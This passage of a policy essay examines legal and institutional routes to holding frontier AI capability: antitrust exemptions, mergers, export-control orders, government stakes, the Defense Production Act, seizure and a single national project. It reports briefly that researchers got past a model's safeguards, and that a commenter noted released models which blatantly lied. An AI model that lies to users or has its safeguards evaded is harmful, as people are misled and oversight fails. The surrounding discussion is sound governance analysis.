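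The scope of an exemption makes a big difference to a hold. Amodei asked for an exemption covering conversations, which would let companies compare test results or warn each other about dangerous behaviour in a model, but would not clearly let them agree to stop. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

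Others share the administration's suspicion. Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. President Trump had already rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

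Even a broad exemption would not penalize a company for defecting, so any company could abandon the hold as soon as it thought it could win. An exemption might lower each company's yearly chance of defecting in the survival formula, by letting the companies write down a limit and check compliance. Only a regulator, or a contract that courts will enforce, can supply the binding rule in Gan's model.

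A business review letter is a more modest option. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department's antitrust division, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance of this kind would still help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but readers might have expected a lobby to find more support for an exemption.

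Guidance would suit some kinds of cooperation well. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. That is probably right for shared tests, incident reports and common evaluators. A guidance letter is less suited to a hold, because it reflects only the department's present intentions, which can change with the administration, and it does not bind private plaintiffs. The *Buist* subscribers could have sued even if all four companies had held a favourable letter.

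The strongest existing tool is probably section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies when there is a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A president could use it to support a hold without waiting for Congress, but would have no reason to if they thought the companies were trying to keep out competitors.

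The same administration has been willing to order companies to slow down. Nolan describes how Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and how officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those orders concerned access to finished models, while a hold has to cover training. But they raised no section 1 question, because each company was obeying the government and had made no agreement with its rivals.

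### What a merger changes

A merger removes the problem under section 1 of the Sherman Act, since a conspiracy needs at least two parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one actor. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the combined company could freeze the capability of its models, and subscribers could not claim that its two halves had conspired.

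Companies that merge only in form can still be subject to section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a company that 32 American football teams had set up to license their logos. It found that the teams remained separate decision-makers with competing interests, so section 1 still applied to them. It would probably also apply to AI companies that set up a common holding body but kept competing with each other.

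A merger between AI companies may itself be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) bans an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". American antitrust agencies commonly measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the squares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises this total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

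If three frontier companies each held a third of the market, which simplifies the real shares a good deal, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 3,333. A merger between two of them would raise it to about 5,556, and the increase of about 2,222 would be more than twenty times the 100-point threshold. Merging all three would raise the index to its maximum of 10,000. Counting smaller American companies and Chinese models as part of the market would lower these figures, but hardly enough to bring a merger between two leaders below the threshold.

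Safety is no easier to use as a defense for a merger than for an agreement challenged under section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that wider social or economic benefits can't save a merger that substantially lessens competition. The federal government could still choose not to challenge such a merger, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and European and British authorities run their own reviews.

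Merger approval could also take too long. In-depth reviews of large mergers often last about a year, while the American lead over China is about six months. A merger that companies arranged in response to an emergency could still be awaiting approval when the emergency ended, whether well or badly.

Small acquisitions are much easier than large mergers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act is about competition for customers, so buying a laboratory with almost no revenue attracts little objection, even if the laboratory could train a frontier model. Such acquisitions may also be more useful than they look, because in the cartel models firms with small shares have the most to gain from breaking an agreement. In March 2024 Microsoft removed a developer without formally buying it. It paid about $650 million to license the technology of Inflection, which had been training models close to the frontier,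 and hired most of its staff. Inflection then turned to other business.

The frontier companies have barely tried to merge. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic, but no merger followed. Altman returned within days. Anthropic has since become a public company, so its shareholders would also have to accept the terms of any merger today.

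A merger would also make it lawful for the merged company to hold capability but, unlike a treaty or a rule, would not commit it to doing so. The new management could use its combined chips and staff to scale faster, and customers would have lost the competitor that might have objected. Regulators sometimes approve a merger on conditions that a court can enforce, but those conditions normally exist to preserve competition. Requiring the merged company to stop improving its main product would go against that purpose.

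### Joint ventures and OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Companies can also pool some of their work and otherwise stay separate. Congress encouraged this with a 1984 law on cooperative research, later extended to joint production. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance are liable for actual rather than treble damages. The law would suit a joint safety research laboratory but not an agreement to hold capability, because it does not cover restrictions on members' own research outside the venture, except those that protect shared secrets.

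Companies could get round this by handing all their frontier training to a joint venture. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court treated a refining venture between Texaco and Shell as a single firm when it set prices for its own petrol. An AI venture that owned its members' training chips and employed their researchers might likewise be a single firm when it decided how capable its models should be. Google and Meta could keep their search and advertising businesses, so they would give up less than in a full merger. Forming the venture would still require approval under section 7, and each member would need to give up the ability to train a frontier model elsewhere, or the number of developers able to defect would stay the same.

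In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and expressed concern that the last stage of developing it could become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

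If OpenAI kept the promise, there would be one fewer frontier developer without an acquisition. OpenAI has never invoked it. By September 2026, circumstances were starting to resemble those that would trigger it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, and leaders of both companies expected AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. In response to Amodei's essay, Altman agreed about pace, but OpenAI continued to compete.

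The clause is easy to avoid. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival is close to building AGI, and what counts as assistance. A company that falls behind has a strong incentive to believe it is about to catch up. The charter is a statement of OpenAI's principles, so it's hard to see how Anthropic could enforce it.

Antitrust law complicates even a sincere attempt by OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI could stop training frontier models on its own without breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act. But if it negotiated its exit with Anthropic through the "case-by-case agreements" that its charter foresees, the two competitors would be agreeing that one should leave the market, which is a serious offence. They would have to structure the exit as an acquisition, subject to section 7 of the Clayton Act.

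### New laboratories

The main weakness of merging as a way to hold capability is that staff can leave the merged company and found another. Departures to found new companies have already shaped the industry, as four of the seven leading American companies on IFP's list have founders who came from OpenAI.

| Company | Founder from OpenAI | Start | First large funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei and colleagues | Early 2021 | $124 million, May 2021 |
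| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI | July 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | $1 billion, September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | February 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 |

Investors gave Sutskever's company a billion dollars three months after it started, when it had no product. Reaching the frontier takes longer. Anthropic needed about three years to release a model that matched OpenAI's best. xAI needed about a year and a half, but it had far more money and could use methods that others had already worked out.

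The survival formula gives a rough estimate of how much new laboratories could offset the benefit of a merger. Merging three leaders into one saves two developer-years for each year of the hold. Suppose the merger causes one extra laboratory to form at the start of each year, and each takes two years to reach the limit. In a three-year hold, the merger saves six developer-years and the newcomers add one, so the merger still helps. In a seven-year hold, the merger saves 14 and the newcomers add 15. If newcomers need only one year to reach the limit, they cancel the whole benefit by the end of the fifth year.

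These rates are guesses, but re-entry would plausibly be a modest problem for a hold of a year or two and make a ten-year hold fail. Newcomers might also catch up faster during a hold than they do today, for the same reasons that existing followers might.

A merged company has few lawful ways to stop people leaving. California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor or start one, but makes an exception for owners who sell their business. A merger could therefore prevent the founders and other large shareholders from competing for some years, which would help because investors back well-known people. Researchers who own few shares are much harder to restrict.

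*Copperweld* arose from this problem. Copperweld had bought a maker of steel tubing, and a former manager of that business set up a rival, Independence Tube. Copperweld warned other companies against dealing with Independence, and one supplier cancelled Independence's order for a tubing mill. Independence found another supplier and began production the following year.

Researchers who think the freeze is unnecessary have the strongest reason to leave a company that has stopped scaling, so new laboratories formed during a hold would probably be more willing to defect than the companies their founders left. Founders can have other motives. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over safety, and Sutskever named his company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever signed the July statement, as Willison (2026) noted, and so did John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who added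 that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Agreements between existing companies don't bind new ones, and every merger leaves more senior researchers without a company to run. To start a new laboratory, they would need money and many chips. Investors will supply the money as long as they expect a return, so a merged company that wanted to keep newcomers out would need someone else to withhold the chips.

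## Government takeover and a single national project

Unlike a merged company, a government can withhold chips from new laboratories, forbid a training run and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or of effective control over it, to the state. American officials could do this through licences and export-control orders, shares in the companies, compulsory contracts, and purchase or seizure. In 2026 they used export controls against one frontier developer, discussed taking shares in three, and threatened one with the Defense Production Act.

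### Licences and export-control orders

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release. The reviews may take up to 30 days, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. A president needs a statute to impose licences, and the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out that this order invoked none.

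Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a licence requirement to stop a model anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. After learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On 12 June the department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order after 18 days.

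Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

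The legal case for export controls is stronger for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that weights never leave the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign researchers. That could considerably slow the training of the next model, but it would also shut out some of the researchers doing the safety work that a hold is meant to allow time for.

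The bigger gap in export controls is that Americans who train a model in Texas and use it only inside their own company export nothing, so they could break a hold without needing a licence.

Officials can gain more influence over labs by threatening them. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI let the government vet the first customers for GPT-5.6, although it objected to this becoming the "long-term default". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. When Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government earlier access to new ones and significant compute for testing (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

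Such pressure is a poor basis for a hold because outsiders cannot see its terms. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the administration had reportedly finished its model-review framework in August but declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered.

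A statute requiring a licence for every training run above a set size, with serious penalties, would hold capability much better. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments. For a hold, Congress would need to extend that process to training.

### Government shares

A shareholder with enough votes can stop a company from the inside. The US government already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing firms, often in exchange for federal money that originally came without that condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Intel, for example, gave up about a tenth of its shares in 2025. In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump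 agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

These deals depend on the company's consent, since a company can generally choose who gets its shares. OpenAI has reportedly suggested giving the government a 5% stake. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), but the government couldn't stop a training run with 5% of the votes. Anthropic stayed out of the proposed fund for donated shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

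Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have real control over the leading AI companies. The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock* describes his bill as a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. The bill relies on Congress's power to tax. Owners would probably argue in court that it takes their property without payment, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

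If the bill survived, directors chosen by the public fund could lawfully vote for a hold, because OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. But a state that owns shares for the income has a reason to keep scaling. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. If the public owned half of it and a hold cut the share price by a fifth, the public would lose $175 billion.

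A "golden share" avoids this problem because it carries a veto but little or no financial value. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share allows the president to block plant closures and moves of production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs above the agreed limit. However, the government could demand one from U.S. Steel only because it could block the foreign takeover, and it has no comparable leverage over OpenAI.

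China has used something similar for years. State bodies have taken stakes of about 1% in important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, along with a seat on the board. A 1% stake matters there because the state has many other ways of punishing a company, so it is weak evidence of what a 5% stake would achieve in the United States.

### Compulsory contracts under the Defense Production Act

Besides protecting voluntary agreements under section 708, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and complete them ahead of other work. This power comes from section 101, which also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Another section lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used the Act in January 2024 to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak 2024, *AI companies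 to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement a year later.

The Pentagon raised the Act again in February 2026, in an ultimatum to Anthropic over the company's limits on government use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk instead of using the Act.

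In that case the government wanted more use of AI, and the Act suits that kind of demand. It can force a company to do something for the state, whereas a hold needs companies to refrain from doing something for themselves. The Act could still produce a hold indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggested that the government might claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would amount to a ban without any change of ownership, though Hastings-Woodhouse added that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

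The Act gives opponents an argument. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the state can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Chips might pass that test if the government had a real use for them. A government could, for instance, order companies to use most of their compute for safety research on existing models, leaving too little for a larger training run. A judge would ask whether defence required the research or whether the research was a pretext for the ban.

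Compulsory contracts give companies legal protection that voluntary agreements do not. Companies that obey an order under the Act are not liable for damages that result from obeying it, so subscribers like the *Buist* plaintiffs could not win compensation for products that the order delayed.

But most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and some critics already think presidents abuse it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has turned from a means of wartime mobilisation into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

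### Purchase and seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president may take private property only with authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. In a concurring opinion that courts still follow, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against its will.

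A president who seized OpenAI today would probably lose in the same way. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A 1948 law on military conscription still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. That law covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and applying it to a whole AI company would require a bold reading.

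Congress could authorise a takeover, and it can move fast. In 2008 it gave a regulator new powers over the huge mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator took control of both less than six weeks later. However, both companies were close to failure and their directors agreed to the takeover, whereas healthy companies would fight one.

The government would also have to pay for the companies. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally set this at market value. On the figures above, OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. That excludes Google, whose AI laboratory the government would have to either separate from the rest of the business or buy along with it.

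A temporary takeover might cost much less. When President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, Congress paid the owners a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over three earlier years, and the owners got the railways back in 1920. A hold is also meant to be temporary, so rent is the more natural model. But that formula would not work for a company that has been losing money, so a court would have to estimate the value of the right to run a frontier developer for two years.

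The main weakness in the case for buying AI companies to enforce a hold is that taking a company over is legally very different from ordering it to stop. A state can generally forbid a dangerous activity without paying those who profited from it. In 1887, the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer it had put out of business by banning alcohol. Under a hold, AI companies could still sell their existing models, so a claim for compensation would probably fail. Ownership would also let the state see everything the developer is doing and dismiss its managers without proving that they broke a rule. Whether those powers are worth trillions of dollars depends on how well a regulator could monitor a private company.

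### Reasons for and against public ownership

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalizing frontier AI without paying its owners. He treats this as a question of sovereignty, arguing that a few very rich people control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction and that the public has to take it from them. He cites the industry's own forecasts, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and the threat to white-collar jobs. He also objects that the regulation Anthropic wants would let the government block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

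Ackerman sees the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation. The Act doesn't currently allow this, and the Fifth Amendment would block confiscation even if Congress voted for it. The argument about danger is stronger, but it supports public control of AI rather than public ownership of the companies. Ackerman also does not propose freezing capability.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition between firms reveals which ideas work, and that under public ownership officials would instead choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also fears for free speech and national competitiveness, and prefers broad taxes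 and rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for embracing state ownership after years of denouncing socialism.

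The worry about lost innovation is a weaker objection to a hold than to nationalization in general, because supporters of a hold have already accepted slower progress at the frontier for a time. It still applies to safety research, since nobody knows which approach to alignment will work and a single project might commit everyone's pooled compute to the wrong one.

### Designs for a national project

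The best-known forecast of a national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it "The Project" in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start one by 2027 or 2028, once officials grasped the military importance of superintelligence. The leading laboratories would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies might end up like defence contractors. Aschenbrenner argued that private companies can't keep Chinese spies away from their model weights and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. Two and a half years later, the government has restricted companies and bargained with them but has not merged any.

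In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for AI supplies. Despite the name, the plan would have kept the companies separate, with one big funder, so it would not have reduced the number of developers able to break a hold.

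Researchers who write about "soft nationalization" doubt that the government will ever create a single project. They expect it to add controls one at a time as its security worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. These controls would include resident inspectors, government directors on company boards, approval of large training runs and vetting of customers. The events of 2026 fit this prediction well so far. Approval of training runs would matter far more for a hold than the other controls, and a government could introduce it without any of them.

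Hastings-Woodhouse took a single government-run project as given and asked what would make it safer. The project would need:

- reports to its leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list;
- risk thresholds at which development must stop, with both technical staff and leaders able to call an emergency pause;
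- a board of technical experts whom Congress has empowered to approve or refuse new training runs;
- internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks;
- a group to follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of weights;
- a programme to develop verification for international agreements;
- limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

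Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. This is the only one of these designs that includes a way to slow or stop development, though someone would still have to be willing to use it.

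If all twelve leading developers could defect from the first day, which exaggerates the danger, and each had a 5% yearly chance of doing so, a three-year hold would have a 16% chance of lasting. Merging the seven American developers into one project with the same 5% chance would raise that to 40%. The gain would disappear if the project's yearly chance of breaking the hold reached 30%, which is the chance that at least one of the seven separate companies would break it in a given year. This calculation does not show whether a government project would be that likely to break the hold.

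### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once put a whole frontier technology under a single state body. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb programme from the army on 1 January 1947. Only the government could own fissionable material or, with small exceptions for research, the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. Information about weapons and the production of fissionable material was secret from the moment anyone discovered it, in or out of government, and disclosing it to harm the country could be punished by death.

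Companies and universities still did most of the work. The commission inherited roughly 4,000 civilian government employees and nearly 38,000 employees of contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. A national AI project could copy this arrangement, in which the state owns the dangerous assets and decides how to use them, while companies and universities supply the staff.

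Within the United States, the government has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, though Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence in 1954 and own nuclear fuel in 1964. No American company ever tried to build a bomb, which would have required enormous plants and material that only the government had. But the monopoly did not restrain the government itself, which increased its stockpile from about nine warheads in 1946 to more than 2,000 in 1955.

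Starting was much easier than it would be for AI because the government had paid for the whole programme, so Congress had no thriving industry to buy out and no shareholders to fight. A national AI project would have to deal with companies worth trillions and with customers who depend on them.

The United States lost its monopoly in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that spies inside the American programme had helped it build. Britain had contributed scientists to the wartime project, but the 1946 Act cut off nearly all cooperation with it. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Ministers had other motives too, including national prestige, and might have gone ahead anyway. Still, the Act that limited bomb-making in the United States to a single organisation also gave a close ally a reason to build its own bomb.

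## Whether a national project would use its lead to hold or to race

The American government used its atomic monopoly to build more bombs, but supporters of a national AI project hope that a government would use a lead in AI to pause development. They expect a country that pools its compute in one project to extend its lead over rivals until it can freeze capability for a while on its own. This hold needs no treaty, but it can last only until a rival catches up.

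For consolidation to lead to a hold, it has to make the front-runner faster, the rival has to speed up by much less, nobody can steal the front-runner's models, and the people in charge have to stop when the time comes.

### How pooled compute turns into time

Suppose a country is nine months ahead, pools its compute, and runs at 1.3 times its former speed for a year. It makes 15.6 months of progress at the old pace while its rival makes 12, so its lead grows to 12.6 months. Now suppose the rival also pools its compute and runs at 1.2 times its former speed. After a year the gap is 10.2 months of progress at the old pace, but the rival can now cover it in 8.5 months, so the leader could hold for about two weeks less than if neither country had pooled its compute.

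The next table uses the same illustrative speeds and adds two cases in which merging slows the front-runner. The front-runner would have reached the capability limit in 15.6 months at its old pace.

| Case | Front-runner reaches limit (months) | Rival reaches limit (months) | Longest hold (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody consolidates | 15.6 | 24.6 | 9.0 |
| Front-runner at 1.3, rival unchanged | 12.0 | 24.6 | 12.6 |
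| Front-runner at 1.3, rival at 1.2 | 12.0 | 20.5 | 8.5 |
| Front-runner at 0.8, rival unchanged | 19.5 | 24.6 | 5.1 |
| Front-runner at 0.8, rival at 1.2 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 1.0 |

In general, if the front-runner leads by L months and the limit is D months away at the old pace, the hold can last (L + D)/b − D/a months, where a and b are the new speeds of the front-runner and the rival as multiples of the old pace. With the numbers above, the front-runner is worse off if the rival speeds up by more than 17% in response. Moving staff and chips also takes time, and each month the project stands still shortens the hold by a month.

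If the rival keeps its old pace, it reaches the limit after 24.6 months with or without pooling. Pooling only gets the front-runner there sooner, which gives people more months to work with AI systems strong enough to help with safety research but fewer months to prepare for them. If the rival speeds up in response, it arrives four months earlier, which leaves less total time for preparation and research.

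The actual American lead is closer to six months than nine. The United States would need 20 months to extend a six-month lead to a year if it ran at 1.3 times its old speed and its rival did not respond. Extending the lead to three years, the top of the range Greenblatt gave for an effort backed only by the US government, would take more than eight years. Leaders would also want to restart before the rival caught up. If they kept three months in reserve, a six-month lead would allow only a three-month hold.

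### Whether one Western project would pull ahead

The fullest analysis of consolidation in the West is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who call it a rough research note. They define centralisation as only one organisation doing pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Under this definition, a government that approves every training run at three companies has not centralised development. "Western" in practice means American, because they expect powerful AI to arrive too soon for any country except the United States and China to build it.

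Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to reduce racing between Western developers, though maybe not by much, because teams inside a project can still race each other and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since it leads companies to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

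In a later exchange under *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum copy of the essay, a critic pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One of the essay's two authors agreed that this slightly weakened the case for competition, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do better.

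The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a big lead has less reason to race, so speeding up American development could make the United States more willing to slow down later. But Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons this might not happen. China might centralise as well, and do it faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes the chips American developers depend on. And leaders act on the lead they believe they have, which may differ from the real one.

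John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on *Should there be just one western AGI project* that the essay had missed the most important consideration, which is that centralisation would probably slow progress massively. He did not see the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it started. He thought fusion power was a closer parallel. It had many small projects in the 1960s, until supporters of one very large reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century. Other commenters replied that fusion needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty may have caused the centralisation.

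One of the two essayists accepted that a slowdown could favour centralising by leaving more time for alignment work, but did not want to gain that time by making the project less competent. This objection is serious for a one-sided hold, because a project running at 0.8 times the old speed takes longer to reach the limit but has about five months there instead of nine, or one month if the rival consolidates successfully.

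Another commenter thought a merged project would be slower because research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, software and which ideas to try, and a single project would probably make these decisions worse than the best of several competing companies. Either Hadshar or Davidson tentatively agreed that a merger would slow the United States down, but could imagine changing their mind if it brought together enough additional compute.

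Nobody has pooled a country's frontier compute, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. In an essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and said that democracies have a substantial lead in it. Yet that advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only months in model capability, partly because of distillation and chip smuggling.

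There is more evidence about how China might react, but it is mixed. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a tool for other ends. If so, they might not answer an American project with one of their own. But they set that goal while the United States had several private companies and no national project. In defending the essay, Hadshar or Davidson argued that the decision itself would alarm China, because if the United States put everything into building AGI as soon as possible, China would conclude that it should do the same.

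China would probably also gain proportionally more from pooling than the United States would. American compute is already concentrated in a few large companies, while China's smaller supply is spread over many developers. A Chinese merger could therefore increase the best team's chips by a larger factor, if the government could make the companies cooperate. This makes the 17% threshold look easy to cross.

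### How one project changes the risk of theft

A rival that steals the weights of the front-runner's best model no longer has to catch up. Information security is therefore at least as important as speed for maintaining a hold.

A single project has fewer separate systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. They add that it could employ many more people than the companies it replaced, giving thieves more people to bribe or recruit. In their example, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000. The government could instead secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. They tentatively conclude that consolidation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is among the most capable and would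 have the strongest motive.

The critics in *Should there be just one western AGI project* thought this understated the benefit, because companies differ in how much they care about security and a thief needs to breach only the weakest. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. A thief might have a 50% chance of success against a single project. Splitting the effort among three companies might lower the chance against each to 33%, but the chance of at least one success would be 70%.

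Those numbers can be used to estimate how long a hold would last, assuming theft ends it at once. Three companies with a nine-month lead and a 70% chance of theft would get an expected hold of 2.7 months. A single project with a 12.6-month lead and a 50% chance would get 6.3. Better security alone would raise the companies' expected hold to 4.5 months, while the longer lead alone would raise it to 3.8. If the rival consolidated too, cutting the lead to 8.5 months, the single project would still have a longer expected hold than the three companies unless its chance of theft rose above 68%.

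Hadshar or Davidson replied that the companies don't need to match a single project's security, only to be secure enough. They expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects at level 4, and perhaps level 5, of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 is meant to stop most of their top-priority operations too. The critics expected companies to fall short of this, and nothing since suggests that several have reached it.

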